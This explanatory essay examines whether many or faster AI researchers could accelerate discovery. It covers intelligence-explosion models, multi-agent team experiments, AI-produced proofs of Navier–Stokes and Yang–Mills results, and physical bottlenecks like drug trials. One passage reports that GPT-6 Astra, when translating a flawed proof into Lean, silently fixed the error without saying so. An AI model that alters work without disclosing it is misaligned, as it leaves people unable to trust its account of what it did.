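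The standard equation may also have the wrong mathematical form. It uses a power law, but the futurist Ramez Naam argues in an October 2026 essay on the blog Noahpinion that the results so far from large teams of AI agents better fit weaker kinds of return. Under a power law with λ = 0.1, having 1,024 times as many researchers doubles the pace of discovery, and another 1,024-fold increase doubles it again. If returns are logarithmic, each such increase adds only the same fixed amount to the pace, and returns can be weaker still.

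Making researchers think faster avoids the diminishing returns of adding more of them. If every researcher works ten times faster, they get through the same work, including any duplication, in a tenth of the time, provided that nothing else holds them up. With λ = 0.5 again, a thousand times as many researchers at human speed would make progress about 32 times as fast as the original group. A hundred times as many researchers at ten times human speed would do the same amount of thinking but make progress 100 times as fast. For research with λ below 1, increasing the speed of the minds in Amodei's country of geniuses therefore helps more than increasing their number by the same factor.

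### Why no fixed exponent can hold without limit

The standard equation allows research to go arbitrarily fast with enough researchers, for any positive λ, however small. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, an analysis for Epoch AI, calls this implausible and gives the example of a robot factory that wants to make robots faster or more cheaply. No number of today's engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find an improvement, put it in place and test it, probably over several rounds.

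Two research teams that do the same work produce only one discovery between them, because a second copy of a design adds nothing to the first. By contrast, a company that doubles everything it uses to make shoes can make at least twice as many by repeating the same process. Extra researchers help only if someone can divide the research into different useful tasks, have people do them at the same time and combine the results.

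Trammell calls the means of doing this "parallelization technology". It includes an accurate simulator of the production line, which would let engineers test many changes at once, and software that coordinates teams of AI agents. Whichever is scarcer, researchers or this technology, limits the effective research effort. If a field can use 10,000 researchers at a time, going from 1,000 to 10,000 speeds it up by whatever λ implies, but going from 10,000 to a million adds nothing until someone raises the limit. Raising the limit is itself a research problem, and only a limited number of researchers can usefully work on it at a time.

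Trammell thinks the main constraint on discovery in the past was usually a shortage of researchers. If so, historical estimates of λ come from fields that were below their limits, and we can learn very little from them about where those limits are.

Trammell argues that no laboratory could have enough chips to run every possible experiment at once and keep the best result. Even if each parameter of a 10-trillion-parameter model could take only two values, there would be 2 to the power of 10 trillion possible models. With today's technology, a device that could store them all would be so large that light would take far longer than the age of the universe to cross it. Laboratories therefore have to choose their experiments, and they choose better once they know how earlier ones turned out. Some computations in a training run also can't start until others finish, so extra chips let a laboratory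 start more runs but can't always shorten a single run.

AI researchers may still be much easier to coordinate than human ones, because new copies start with the same background as their colleagues and can share code and experiment logs directly. Trammell therefore expects that replacing people with AI could bring a large one-time jump in the number of researchers who can usefully work together. He adds that AIs presumably won't leave to found competing companies, and in some economic models their staying would speed up progress a great deal.

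A lack of diversity is currently a weakness of AI teams. Trammell points out that the biases of one model's copies are highly correlated, and he suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. He thinks AI teams could eventually become more varied than human ones, because developers can alter an artificial network much more easily than a brain. Extra training could give each copy a different expertise and outlook. But copies that differ more would share less background, which may make it harder for them to coordinate.

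### When the researchers improve AI itself

If AI systems do the research on AI, better software lets the same hardware run more researchers, who can improve the software further. Chip design lacks this feedback because better chips don't produce more chip designers. Whether the software loop speeds up or gradually stops depends on how quickly the research gets harder.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson give an example in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Each AI researcher writes one paper a month, and the amount of hardware, which at first can run only one researcher, never changes. After two papers, the software is twice as efficient, so the same hardware can run two researchers. If the next doubling of efficiency takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18 papers, four researchers need four and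 a half months. Progress slows because each doubling takes longer than the last, even though the number of researchers doubles each time.

If the second doubling takes only three papers, the two researchers finish it in a month and a half. If the work keeps rising by half each time, every doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before, and in the toy model infinitely many doublings would fit into eight months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress accelerates if each doubling of efficiency takes less than twice as much work as the one before.

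The same condition follows from the idea production equation. If the number of researchers L is proportional to software quality A, then L^λ is proportional to A^λ, and the right-hand side is proportional to A^(λ+φ). Percentage growth rises over time only if λ + φ is greater than 1. Chan and colleagues write β for 1 − φ and define the returns to research effort, r, as λ/β, so progress accelerates when r is above 1 and slows when it is below 1.

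Falling research productivity stops a feedback loop only if it falls fast enough to cancel the growth in researchers. In chip research, each doubling of effort went with five or six doublings of transistor density, so r was far above 1. If chips had done this research themselves, and their number had grown in proportion to their density, progress would have accelerated. This weakens the support that Moore's law gives to the philosopher David Thorstad's view that AI is unlikely to become vastly more intelligent than people within months or years. His argument, which the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* presents, uses the law as an example of improvements getting harder.

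### What two models assume about extra researchers

Naam says that Eth and Davidson assume twice as many researchers produce twice as many papers, whereas Chan and colleagues assume that doubling research labour raises the pace of software improvement about 2.6-fold. Naam's description matches both papers. In Eth and Davidson's toy model, every researcher writes one paper a month, so λ, the exponent on research labour, is 1. Chan and colleagues use λ = 1.40, and 2^1.40 is about 2.6.

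| After each doubling of software quality | Eth and Davidson, accelerating example | Chan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Value of λ | 1 | 1.40 |
| Research speed multiplies by | 2 | 2.64 |
| Work needed for the next doubling multiplies by | 1.5 | 2.01 |
| The next doubling takes | 75% as long | 76% as long |

Discovery accelerates almost equally in the two models, but for different reasons. In Eth and Davidson's example, whose numbers are illustrative, research gets harder only slowly. In the version Chan and colleagues use, it gets harder much faster, but unusually strong returns to extra researchers offset this.

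A λ above 1 is surprising. It would mean that researchers help one another more than they get in one another's way, yet Chan and colleagues list duplicated effort among the obstacles to an intelligence explosion. They got the figure by averaging estimates for three subfields of AI research from Ho and Whitfill (2025), not by observing what happened when a laboratory hired more people. In *the software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill warn of problems in applying the model to AI. They measured research labour by counting the people who published papers in a field. Computing power grew rapidly over the same years, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from larger computers. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that this would make r look too high.

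Taken literally, λ = 1.4 has strange consequences. Chan and colleagues estimate that one leading developer's hardware could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, while such companies employ thousands of people. A thousandfold increase in labour would make research about 16,000 times faster, so software efficiency that now doubles every 4.5 months would double in 12 minutes.

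Chan and colleagues forecast a slower acceleration. Their calculation starts from today's doubling time of 4.5 months, with no initial jump, and assumes that each doubling takes 76% as long as the last. Progress would then be ten times as fast as today after about 17 months. Even this slower forecast depends on λ as well as r. If λ were 0.5 and β were small enough to leave r unchanged, the same method would give a tenfold speed-up after about 44 months.

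### Is the feedback strong enough?

Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r lie between 1.2 and 1.9, but the 90% intervals for two of the three subfields extend below 1, and one runs from 0.38 to 2.7. Eth and Davidson looked at a wider range of evidence, including estimates of 0.8 for computer chess, 1.4 for image recognition and 3.5 for programs that solve a class of logic problems. They adjusted upwards for improvements that these figures leave out, such as better ways of using a model after its main training, to get roughly 1 to 4. Because computing power had been growing over the periods studied, they then lowered the range to between 0.5 and 2 for a world in which hardware stays fixed. That range includes both acceleration and slowdown, and the adjustments are partly guesswork.

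Software could still improve a lot if r is below 1. Eth and Davidson consider a case where r is 0.7 and software is doubling every month when AI takes over the research. The next doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, but software improves about 30-fold within a year. They expect r to fall towards zero as software nears the limit of what fixed hardware can support. They see no good reason to think that this limit is only slightly above the first systems able to replace human researchers.

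Trammell's limit on useful researchers adds another condition, and he distinguishes three cases:

- If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as research effort grows, the standard result survives.
- If it improves more slowly than research effort but faster than the technological frontier, there is still an explosion, but a slower one.
- If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely.

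Eth and Davidson's accelerating example illustrates these cases if we measure the frontier by the work that the next doubling takes. That work rises by half each time, at first from two papers to three, while the number of researchers doubles. If the laboratory can use all the new researchers, the second doubling takes 1.5 months, compared with two months for the first. If the number it can use rises by only 75%, the second doubling takes about 1.7 months. If that number rises by only half, every doubling takes two months, and the researchers it can't use contribute nothing.

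We can't determine which case applies from past data on software and research effort. Trammell accepts that the data can be evidence against an explosion, since the loop fails in his model too if software has improved more slowly than research effort has grown. But if software has improved faster, the outcome still depends on how quickly the limit rises, which he says researchers have barely studied.

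Computing power could also hold the loop back, because researchers need it for experiments. Whitfill and Wu, in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), describe the relationship between researchers and computing power with an elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, more thinking can largely make up for fewer experiments. If it is below 1, adding researchers to a fixed stock of chips speeds up progress less and less. Chan and colleagues report that, on the limited data available, software alone could not produce an intelligence explosion if experiments had to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. It is unclear whether they have to, since laboratories can already predict some results from very small models.

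All these calculations assume that AI can do every part of the research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) assumes instead that some research tasks always need a person. Chan and colleagues cite a model in which rapid automation of both software and hardware research can overcome such tasks, which may at first seem to rule out a software explosion. They add that nobody has data on which tasks will stay difficult to automate, or how much those tasks would slow everything else.

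Chan and colleagues say that the productivity gains from AI in AI research are not yet large enough for an explosion, though they think newer systems are probably getting close. Naam is more doubtful, and tentatively estimates that today's feedback loop has a fifth to a tenth of the necessary strength. He notes that OpenAI's token use per researcher grew 124-fold, while experiments per researcher grew only 1.6-fold. If tokens are used to measure the number of researchers and experiments to measure progress, λ is only about 0.1. Neither measure is reliable, because a shortage of chips could limit the number of experiments while their quality improved.

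Trammell proposes a more direct test. Researchers could give larger and larger populations of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and compare their progress over a fixed period. The time limit would help separate the effect of adding agents from the effect of ideas getting harder to find. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how much those tools raise the number of agents that can usefully work at once.

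## What have experiments with many AI agents shown?

A team of AI agents may finish a divisible job sooner than one agent would, or it may solve a problem that one agent can't solve at all. A research tool from Anthropic, in which one copy of its model Claude directs several others, seems to offer both gains. According to Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025), working in parallel cut the time for complex queries by up to 90%. The team also scored 90.2% higher than a single agent on Anthropic's own test of research tasks, which looks like a gain in ability.

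However, the team used 3.75 times as many tokens as the single agent, so its higher score may have come mostly from more thinking rather than teamwork. Epoch AI argues that one agent could not have used the extra tokens well. It would have had to keep them all in one context, the text that a model can take into account at once, and language models still handle very long contexts badly. A team avoids this problem by giving each agent a shorter text to work with, but this advantage would shrink if single agents became better at using long contexts.

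### A million attempts at one problem

The simplest way to use many copies is to let each of them try the whole problem. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. All of k independent attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If an agent has a one-in-a-million chance of proving a theorem on each attempt, a million independent attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one proof, and three million have a 95% chance.

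| Chance that one attempt succeeds | 1,000 attempts | 1 million attempts | 1 billion attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | Almost certain | Almost certain |
| 1 in a million | 0.1% | 63% | Almost certain |
| 1 in a billion | 0.0001% | 0.1% | 63% |

Here the two gains are partly the same. If an attempt takes a day, one agent would need about 2,700 years to make a million attempts, and it would have the same 63% chance of success. The population can solve in a day what one agent could not solve in any useful time, but it does this by doing the same work faster. If the agent's chance is exactly zero, because the proof needs an idea the agent would never have, adding copies will not help.

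The formula also assumes that someone can recognise the successful attempt, which is hard when success is rare. If agents produce one correct proof in every million attempts, a reviewer who reads a million proofs and wrongly accepts one bad proof in every 10,000 will approve about 100 bad proofs and, on average, one good one. To be useful, a verifier (a test, proof checker or judge that can tell a correct answer from a wrong one) must therefore accept wrong answers much less often than the agents succeed.

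Mathematics has a verifier in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that software can check step by step. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* explains that a model may propose thousands of flawed arguments, but mathematicians need to accept only arguments that pass the check. People still have to confirm that the statement written in Lean matches the problem they wanted to solve.

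Most questions have no verifier like Lean. The copies can vote instead, but voting works only if they are right often enough. A brilliant answer found by one copy in a million would be outvoted. If 101 copies answer a yes-or-no question independently, the majority will be right about 98% of the time when each copy has a 60% chance of being right, but only about 2% of the time when each has a 40% chance.

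### When the copies make the same mistakes

Copies of one model learned from the same data in the same way, so their attempts are unlikely to be fully independent. A model that solves 1% of a set of problems on its first try might have a 1% chance on every problem each time it tries, in which case 100 copies would solve about 63% of the set. Or it might always solve the same few problems and fail on the rest, in which case any number of copies would still solve only 1%. The value of a large population depends on which case a real model is closer to, and the score from one try per problem is the same in both.

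Shared mistakes also weaken voting. In the example of 101 copies that are each right 60% of the time, the majority was right 98% of the time because the errors were independent. If all the copies got the same questions wrong, the majority would be right only 60% of the time, the same as a single copy.

Communication can make agents even more alike. *Scaling Multi-Agent Systems with Prospect-State Propagation* (2026) tested this in simulated populations whose agents all ran on one model, Qwen3-32B. With an existing method, increasing the population from 100 to 500 agents raised the simulation's realism score from 81.8% to 82.0%, but a measure of the agents' diversity fell from 43.2% to 33.3%. The paper attributes this loss of diversity to repeated compression of information, which made the agents behave more alike. With a second method, which preserved more of the differences between agents,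 realism rose from 82.9% to 85.3%, and diversity was still 56.9% with 500 agents.

These numbers measure how realistic a simulation is rather than how well agents solve problems, so they may not carry over to research. But both methods used the same model and similar token budgets, and adding 400 agents raised the score by 0.2 points under one and 2.4 under the other. The benefit of adding agents can therefore depend heavily on how they share information.

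### Teams that share a fixed budget

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team to find out when teams help. The study tested 260 combinations of model, team structure and task, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The tasks came from six benchmarks, or standard tests, covering web browsing, financial analysis, planning in a game, office work, software engineering and work at a computer terminal. On each task, the single agents and teams had the same instructions, tools and computing budget.

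The four kinds of team differed in how the agents communicated:

- In an independent team, the agents work alone and the system combines their results.
- In a centralised team, one agent hands out the work and checks what comes back.
- In a decentralised team, the agents send messages directly to one another.
- A hybrid team has a coordinator but also lets the other agents talk among themselves.

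| Task | Team | Score relative to a single agent |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | Centralised | 80.8% higher |
| Web browsing | Decentralised | 9.2% higher |
| Planning in a game | All four kinds | 39% to 70% lower |

These are relative changes, so a gain of 80.8% would raise a score of 30% to about 54%, and a loss of 70% would lower it to 9%.

Teams did well at financial analysis because agents can work on different parts of it separately. In the planning game, each step limits what can come next, so every agent needs to know what has already happened. A single agent can see the whole history, but a team has to condense it into messages, and some of it is lost. Mistakes can also spread from one agent's work to the final answer. By Kim and colleagues' measure, independent teams multiplied errors 17.2-fold and centralised teams only 4.4-fold, because the coordinator caught some errors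 before using the results.

Teams had often looked better in earlier experiments. On HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, performance rose steadily with team size and reached 89% with five agents. Each exercise requires only one answer, so voting can cancel out individual errors, but in a long task an early mistake affects every later step. Kim and colleagues cite a finding that after ten interactions, agents' understanding of their situation overlapped by only 34%.

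Teams also tended to do worse than a single agent on tasks that the single agent already got right more than 45% of the time. These tasks left less room for improvement, so the losses from coordination outweighed the gains. The 45% threshold is a rough guide rather than a general law, because the statistical model behind it explained only about 37% of the variation in results on held-out data. The model was more reliable for choosing a team structure, and identified the best one in 87% of held-out cases.

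These experiments fixed the total budget, so they don't directly test what happens when an operator adds more copies. Ten agents sharing one agent's budget get a tenth each, whereas a million copies on new chips would do a million times as much thinking as one. A larger budget may be why Anthropic's team, which was free to use 3.75 times as many tokens, did so much better than most teams in the controlled comparison. The planning results show that dividing a fixed amount of thinking can worsen performance, but they leave open whether the same teams would have caught up if each agent had had a full budget.

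Coordination still uses extra tokens when the budget can grow. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) measured the tokens that teams used to develop web applications. Use per agent fell as teams grew to about eight agents, then rose, so doubling a team beyond that size more than doubled its total use. These figures measure only token use, and a larger team could still have built a better application.

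A team of AI agents can fail because its router, the agent that assigns the work, doesn't know what the others can do. *MonoScale* (2026) describes a ten-agent team that had every tool it needed to answer a scientific question. The answer was in a picture, but the router kept sending the job to an agent that searched text. After a practice period, the router had a record of each agent's abilities, so it sent the picture to an agent that could interpret images, and the team succeeded. This is a single illustrative case, but the number of agents and their tools were the same before and after, so the failure came from poor organisation.

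### Ten thousand agents and the Navier–Stokes equations

The most famous result from a large team concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for each of which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million, is to determine whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly in three dimensions must always stay smooth. If it doesn't, the equations produce a singularity, or blowup, in which the fluid's speed grows without limit in a finite time. No real fluid can do this, so a blowup would mean that the equations had stopped describing the fluid properly.

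The institute accepts a proof of any one of four statements. Under A and B, the flow stays smooth forever when no outside force acts on it. Under C and D, the flow can break down, and an outside force, such as stirring, is allowed. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, published on 8 September 2026, announced a proof of C and D. It describes a fluid that starts at rest, is driven only by a smooth force and develops a singularity while its energy stays finite. Because the proof uses an outside force, it leaves open whether a fluid can develop a singularity without one.

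Mathematicians had long paid little attention to the outside force, but Scientific American reports that two of them, Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, realised it might be enough to make the equations blow up. About a year before OpenAI's announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, took up this approach with the help of Anthropic's language models. In August 2026 they proved that a similar blowup occurs in the Euler equations, a simpler version without friction.

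OpenAI began its own effort on 1 September, after its researchers heard rumours that someone had solved two Millennium problems. They used an unreleased model that they describe as significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra, the company's most advanced public model. The agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and send messages within their groups. The researchers asked some groups to prove that the flow stays smooth and others to prove that it breaks down.

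They also set some agents to work on easier problems. Nearly 100 of these agents spent about 50 hours on the Euler equations and found a blowup that needs no outside force. This persuaded the researchers that Navier–Stokes was the most promising of the Millennium problems, so they moved agents from the others and gave them the Euler solution. They encouraged the groups to try different approaches and passed each group's most useful ideas to the rest. They switched to a further-trained version of the model when it became available. The successful group had about 10,000 agents running at once and reached a proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra then took another 17 hours to write and check a proof in Lean.

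The agents used about 130 billion output tokens and sent 2.7 million messages while working on Navier–Stokes. If 10,000 agents shared the work equally, each wrote 13 million tokens and sent a message about every 20 minutes. At Epoch AI's estimate of how fast people think, one person would need more than 2,000 years of working days to get through 130 billion tokens, although we don't know how much human thought one of these tokens is worth. The software developer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all the problems would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. The Navier–Stokes share would be about $6.5 million, but the agents used an unreleased model that may cost much more or less to run.

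Together, the agents produced as many tokens as one agent writing at the same pace would have produced in about a century. It is much harder to say whether the problem needed 10,000 agents, because the model, the hints and the number of agents all changed during the effort, and OpenAI reported no run in which 100 or 1,000 agents had the same model and hints. The Euler result, which surprised the researchers, took only about a hundredth as many agents as the final group. Epoch AI had met the same difficulty with OpenAI's earlier gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where it was unclear whether the team of agents or an easier set of questions explained the result.

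People also made several of the important decisions. They chose the problem, moved the agents and carried ideas between groups, as a coordinator would in a centralised team. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) notes that OpenAI's paper acknowledges that mathematicians and AI models worked together. The run is therefore good evidence of what many agents can do with expert direction, but weaker evidence of what they would do alone.

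### How far people have verified the proof

On the day of the announcement, Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported that the Lean check had given mathematicians confidence in the result. Three days later, the Clay Mathematics Institute said the problem had "apparently been settled" and that its review would be "deliberately unhurried", according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*.

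In October, *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) showed that the Lean code and OpenAI's written paper don't contain the same proof. OpenAI's paper bounds a certain function, and the bound depends on four more derivatives of the input than of the output. The closest result in the Lean code needs five, which makes it weaker. Elsewhere, the code proves a different bound from the one in OpenAI's paper, by a different argument.

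They use a much simpler example to show how this can happen. The expression x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, but they wrote a faulty proof of this that mixed up the expression's factors. When they asked GPT-6 Astra to turn the proof into Lean, it fixed the mistake without saying so and returned a correct proof. Lean confirmed that the statement was true, but the written proof was still wrong.

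Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that OpenAI's paper contains an error, and they accept that the Lean code shows the theorem is correct. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the code accurately represents a solution, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. The theorem is therefore very probably true, but the written proof still needs ordinary review.

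UA.News' *Clay Institute has not decided on $1m Riemann hypothesis prize* reports that, by late November 2026, the result had been verified with less confidence than a newer proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Alpöge had produced that proof with Claude, and two organisations that specialise in Lean had certified both the statement and the proof. On 20 November, he and Buckmaster also claimed to have found a Navier–Stokes blowup without an outside force. Hindustan Times reports that nobody can fully check this claim until the pair release a file of numerical data needed for one key step.

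### Problems that were waiting for more people

Another of OpenAI's results suggests which hard problems a larger population might solve. In October, the company announced that a model had proved the first half of the Yang–Mills problem, which asks whether the mathematical theory behind much of particle physics is consistent. A committee of five outside physicists accepted the proof on 10 November after checking that the Lean code matched the problem. They did not claim to fully understand the model's 1,147-page written proof.

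The proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban of Rutgers University developed in the 1980s. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, the physicist Edward Witten saw no obvious obstacle in Balaban's programme except that it was very complicated, and believes ten Balabans would have finished it by the 1990s. If he is right, the field already had the right approach and lacked only enough people who could carry it out. A population of AI minds at Balaban's level would remove that shortage.

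Witten expects the second half of the problem to take much longer, because there is no comparable earlier work to build on. In his view of the 1990s, he is speculating about what might have happened, and he was imagining ten people with Balaban's rare ability. Still, his view illustrates the difference between problems that need more skilled work and problems that need a new idea, and we can infer little from the success of the first half about how useful many agents would be on the second.

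### Many results at once

OpenAI also released 722 mathematical manuscripts in October 2026, of the kind that Genewein and colleagues cite. This is the easiest kind of work to divide, because agents working on one theorem don't have to wait for agents working on another. The number of manuscripts shows that AI mathematicians can work on many problems at once, but not that agents working together can solve harder problems than one agent can. To calculate a success rate, we would also need to know how many problems they tried.

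People struggle to keep up when results arrive in such numbers. Hindustan Times reports that many mathematicians at a Royal Society meeting in London in October criticised AI companies for flooding the field with papers that people can hardly read. Lean can check a formal proof automatically, but people have to decide which theorems matter and work out why they are true. Researchers will find it harder to build on results they can't understand.

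Large software projects also suit parallel work when there is already a finished program to copy. The 500,000-line program mentioned earlier was Bun, which AI translated from the language Zig into Rust at more than 35,000 lines a day. The original program specified what each part of the new one had to do, and engineers can run both versions to check whether they behave alike. Agents building a new product would have less guidance, and a program can pass every test without doing what its users need.

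AI agents can fail at research when they can check only part of their work. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., July 2026) compared agents' work with that of human researchers who had studied the same questions. The agents did the engineering, but those researchers rejected their papers. An agent can find out immediately whether its code runs, but it has no comparable test for whether an experiment answers the question or whether a conclusion is worth publishing. Two cases can't establish how often agents fail in this way, but they are a reason not to treat success in mathematics as evidence about research in general.

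### Do the gains flatten?

Naam argues that enormous populations of agents will disappoint. He accepts that more agents can solve many problems faster, but says the clearest evidence from larger teams shows logarithmic returns or worse when the aim is to solve harder problems. This means each tenfold increase in agents adds no more to a score than the last one did, and the score may stop rising altogether. He thinks AI can keep improving itself only if machine-learning research produces repeated conceptual breakthroughs, and he doubts that even billions of copies of today's models would provide them.

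Naam is right that the number of agents in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run, 10,000, does not show how much each one contributed. Controlled experiments partly support him, since some teams did worse than one agent and some populations barely improved when they grew fivefold. But the experiments also found large gains, and the differences depended mainly on the task and on how the agents worked together. Naam compares his curves with other forecasters' assumptions at 100 agents, then extends the curves to a billion agents, ten million times as many. He acknowledges that he has less experimental data than he would like.

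A logarithmic curve can arise even when agents don't get in one another's way. A test might have ten problems that each agent has a 1 in 10 chance of solving, ten with a 1 in 100 chance, ten with a 1 in 1,000 chance, and so on. Ten agents working independently would typically solve most of the first group between them, and 100 would solve most of the second group too. Each tenfold increase in agents therefore adds about ten problems to the score, which is a logarithmic return. The curve becomes flat once the only problems left are ones that no agent could ever solve.

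This supports Naam's practical point, because each step up in difficulty requires ten times as many agents. But a test score gives every problem the same weight. On the curve just described, going from 100 agents to 10,000 solves only 20 more problems, yet one of those could be worth more than all the easier ones combined. Even if scores rise slowly, we can therefore expect a very large population to make some important discoveries, provided that the agents have some chance of success and a verifier can identify the right answers.

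The strongest reply to Naam is that today's teams of agents may be a poor guide to later ones, an argument Epoch AI made more than a year before his essay. Anthropic coordinated the agents in its research tool by writing detailed instructions that fixed some agents' roles and specified how many agents to start. Users of earlier models similarly had to tell them to think step by step, until developers trained models to do this without prompting. Epoch AI expects that models will also be trained to work in teams without such detailed instructions. With enough practice, agents could learn how many helpers a job needs, how to divide it and what to do when two of them try to change the same file.

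Trained teams might then keep improving at sizes where prompted teams stop improving. The router in the MonoScale example is a small example of this, because practice made a failing team succeed without any new agents. Better coordination is part of what Trammell, in an analysis for Epoch AI, calls parallelization technology. The experiments so far measure what teams can do with current coordination methods, which are only a few years old.

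There are also reasons to doubt that training will solve the problem. Training can't make a task divisible if its steps depend on one another, and Naam suggests that this may be partly true of machine learning research. Epoch AI believes that most economically valuable tasks will divide well, but calls the proportion an open question. It is also risky to assume that agents will cooperate as well as people do. *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future* (2026) points out that human groups can be collectively stupid as well as intelligent, so a society of agents won't necessarily achieve what human society has. *From Model Scaling to System Scaling* (2026) argues that agents don't collaborate reliably unless they have clear rules for communicating and tell one another how uncertain they are.

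Better models could reduce the value of teams. Kim and colleagues cite a study by Gao and others in which the benefit of using several agents shrank as models improved, and the best single models often beat teams. Kim and colleagues likewise found that teams stop helping once a single agent is right about half the time. On the hardest problems, however, a single agent will usually be right far less often than that, so a team could still help.

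In its introduction to Naam's essay, the blog that republished it raised a different objection, that weak returns to agent teams may hardly matter while the models keep improving so fast. That may well be true of AI progress as a whole, but the objection relies on minds getting better rather than more numerous.

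## Which parts of progress cannot be sped up by more thinking?

OpenAI's agents could produce and check their Navier–Stokes proof entirely inside a data centre. Most research also needs something from outside, such as a cell culture, a finished machine or a patient's consent. More or faster minds can speed up the thinking in such research, but the other steps set a minimum on how long it takes.

### Returns to intelligence

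Economists use "marginal return" for what one more unit of an input adds when the other inputs stay the same. An air force with more pilots than planes gains nothing from another pilot. In the essay that introduced his country of geniuses, Amodei suggests thinking about intelligence in the same way, by asking how much being smarter helps with a task, and over what period. He lists five things that can hold a task up however much intelligence is available:

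- The outside world has its own speed. Cells and animals grow at a fixed rate, and scientists often need the result of one experiment before they can plan the next.
- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them.
- Some systems are so complex or chaotic that even a very powerful AI could predict them only slightly further ahead than people can.
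- People impose constraints through laws, habits and politics. Amodei's examples include nuclear power and supersonic flight, which work but which regulation or misplaced fear has held back.
- Physical laws set absolute limits, for instance on how many reliable transistors fit on a chip.

Amodei expects intelligent minds to find ways around many of these obstacles in time, though not around physical laws. Biologists might learn from cells in a dish what they now learn from live animals, and physicists could design a bigger accelerator. A task that more thinking can't speed up this year may therefore go much faster ten years from now.

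For biology, he guesses that powerful AI would deliver the next 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. He is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years but very sceptical of 100 years in one, even though both would be at least a hundred times the normal pace. This is because laboratories can run many series of experiments side by side, but each series needs a certain number of rounds, and a single year is too short to complete them.

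His main evidence that biology lacks thinkers is that people could have made some great discoveries much earlier. Biologists have known since the 1980s of the bacterial genetic sequences behind CRISPR, the gene-editing tool, but took another 25 years to see how to use them for editing. But some of that delay had other causes. Biologists came to suspect that the sequences belonged to an immune system only after they could compare them with many viral genomes, and they confirmed it by experiment only in 2007. A million extra biologists in 1990 would still have needed the genomes and the experiment, although they might have got both sooner.

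Amodei also expects powerful AI to build still more capable AI. He says this will matter less than people imagine, because the other factors will still limit what intelligence can do, in a footnote reproduced in the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*. A reader objects that he writes as though AI would stop at the level of the best people. That objection is about minds more capable than people, and the five limits would still apply to a population of human-level minds.

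### A ten-year drug programme

Suppose that a drug programme takes ten years, three to design the drug and seven to test it in people. These figures are illustrative. If AI made the design instant, the programme would still take seven years, so it would be only about 1.4 times faster. Computer engineers know this result as Amdahl's law. If thinking takes up a fraction f of a project, then even infinitely fast thinking can speed the project up by a factor of no more than

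1 / (1 − f)

In the example, f is 0.3. For a tenfold speed-up, thinking would have to take up at least nine of the ten years.

Designing better drugs could help much more than designing them faster. Suppose that a country's hospitals can test 70 drugs at a time and each drug's trials take seven years, so that ten drugs finish each year. If the success rate rose from one in ten to one in two, the country would get five new drugs a year on average instead of one, though patients would still wait seven years for any particular drug.

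Real drugs fail about as often as in the example and take longer to test. Chi Heem Wong, Kien Wei Siah and Andrew Lo estimated in 2019 that about 14% of drugs that enter clinical trials win approval, but only about 3% of cancer drugs do. A 2021 report by BIO, the US biotechnology trade association, put the overall approval rate at about 8% and the average time from first human trial to approval at ten and a half years. With trials that long, instant design would make the programme only 1.3 times faster. Because most drugs fail, thinking could help much more if it can predict which ones will.

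Better drugs can also be quicker to test. Amodei points out that the average cancer drug extends survival by only a few months, so companies need huge trials to detect the benefit. The number of patients needed falls roughly with the square of the effect, so a drug three times as effective needs about a ninth as many. Companies can recruit a smaller group sooner, but that doesn't change how fast each patient's illness progresses. To find out whether a drug slows ageing, doctors have to wait for people to age, unless they can find an early sign in the body that reliably predicts the outcome.

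Moderna settled on the design of its Covid vaccine within days of scientists publishing the virus's genome. By Amodei's count, the mRNA vaccines still took nine months to win approval, and he thinks two would have been enough. Saving those seven months would have required different trials and quicker decisions by regulators, because the design was ready almost from the start.

### Why one slow task can hold back an economy

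The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986 because a rubber O-ring seal failed in cold weather, although almost everything else on board was working. The economist Charles Jones uses the accident to illustrate "weak links", according to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026). When a product needs all its parts to work, improving the good parts does little if a bad one remains.

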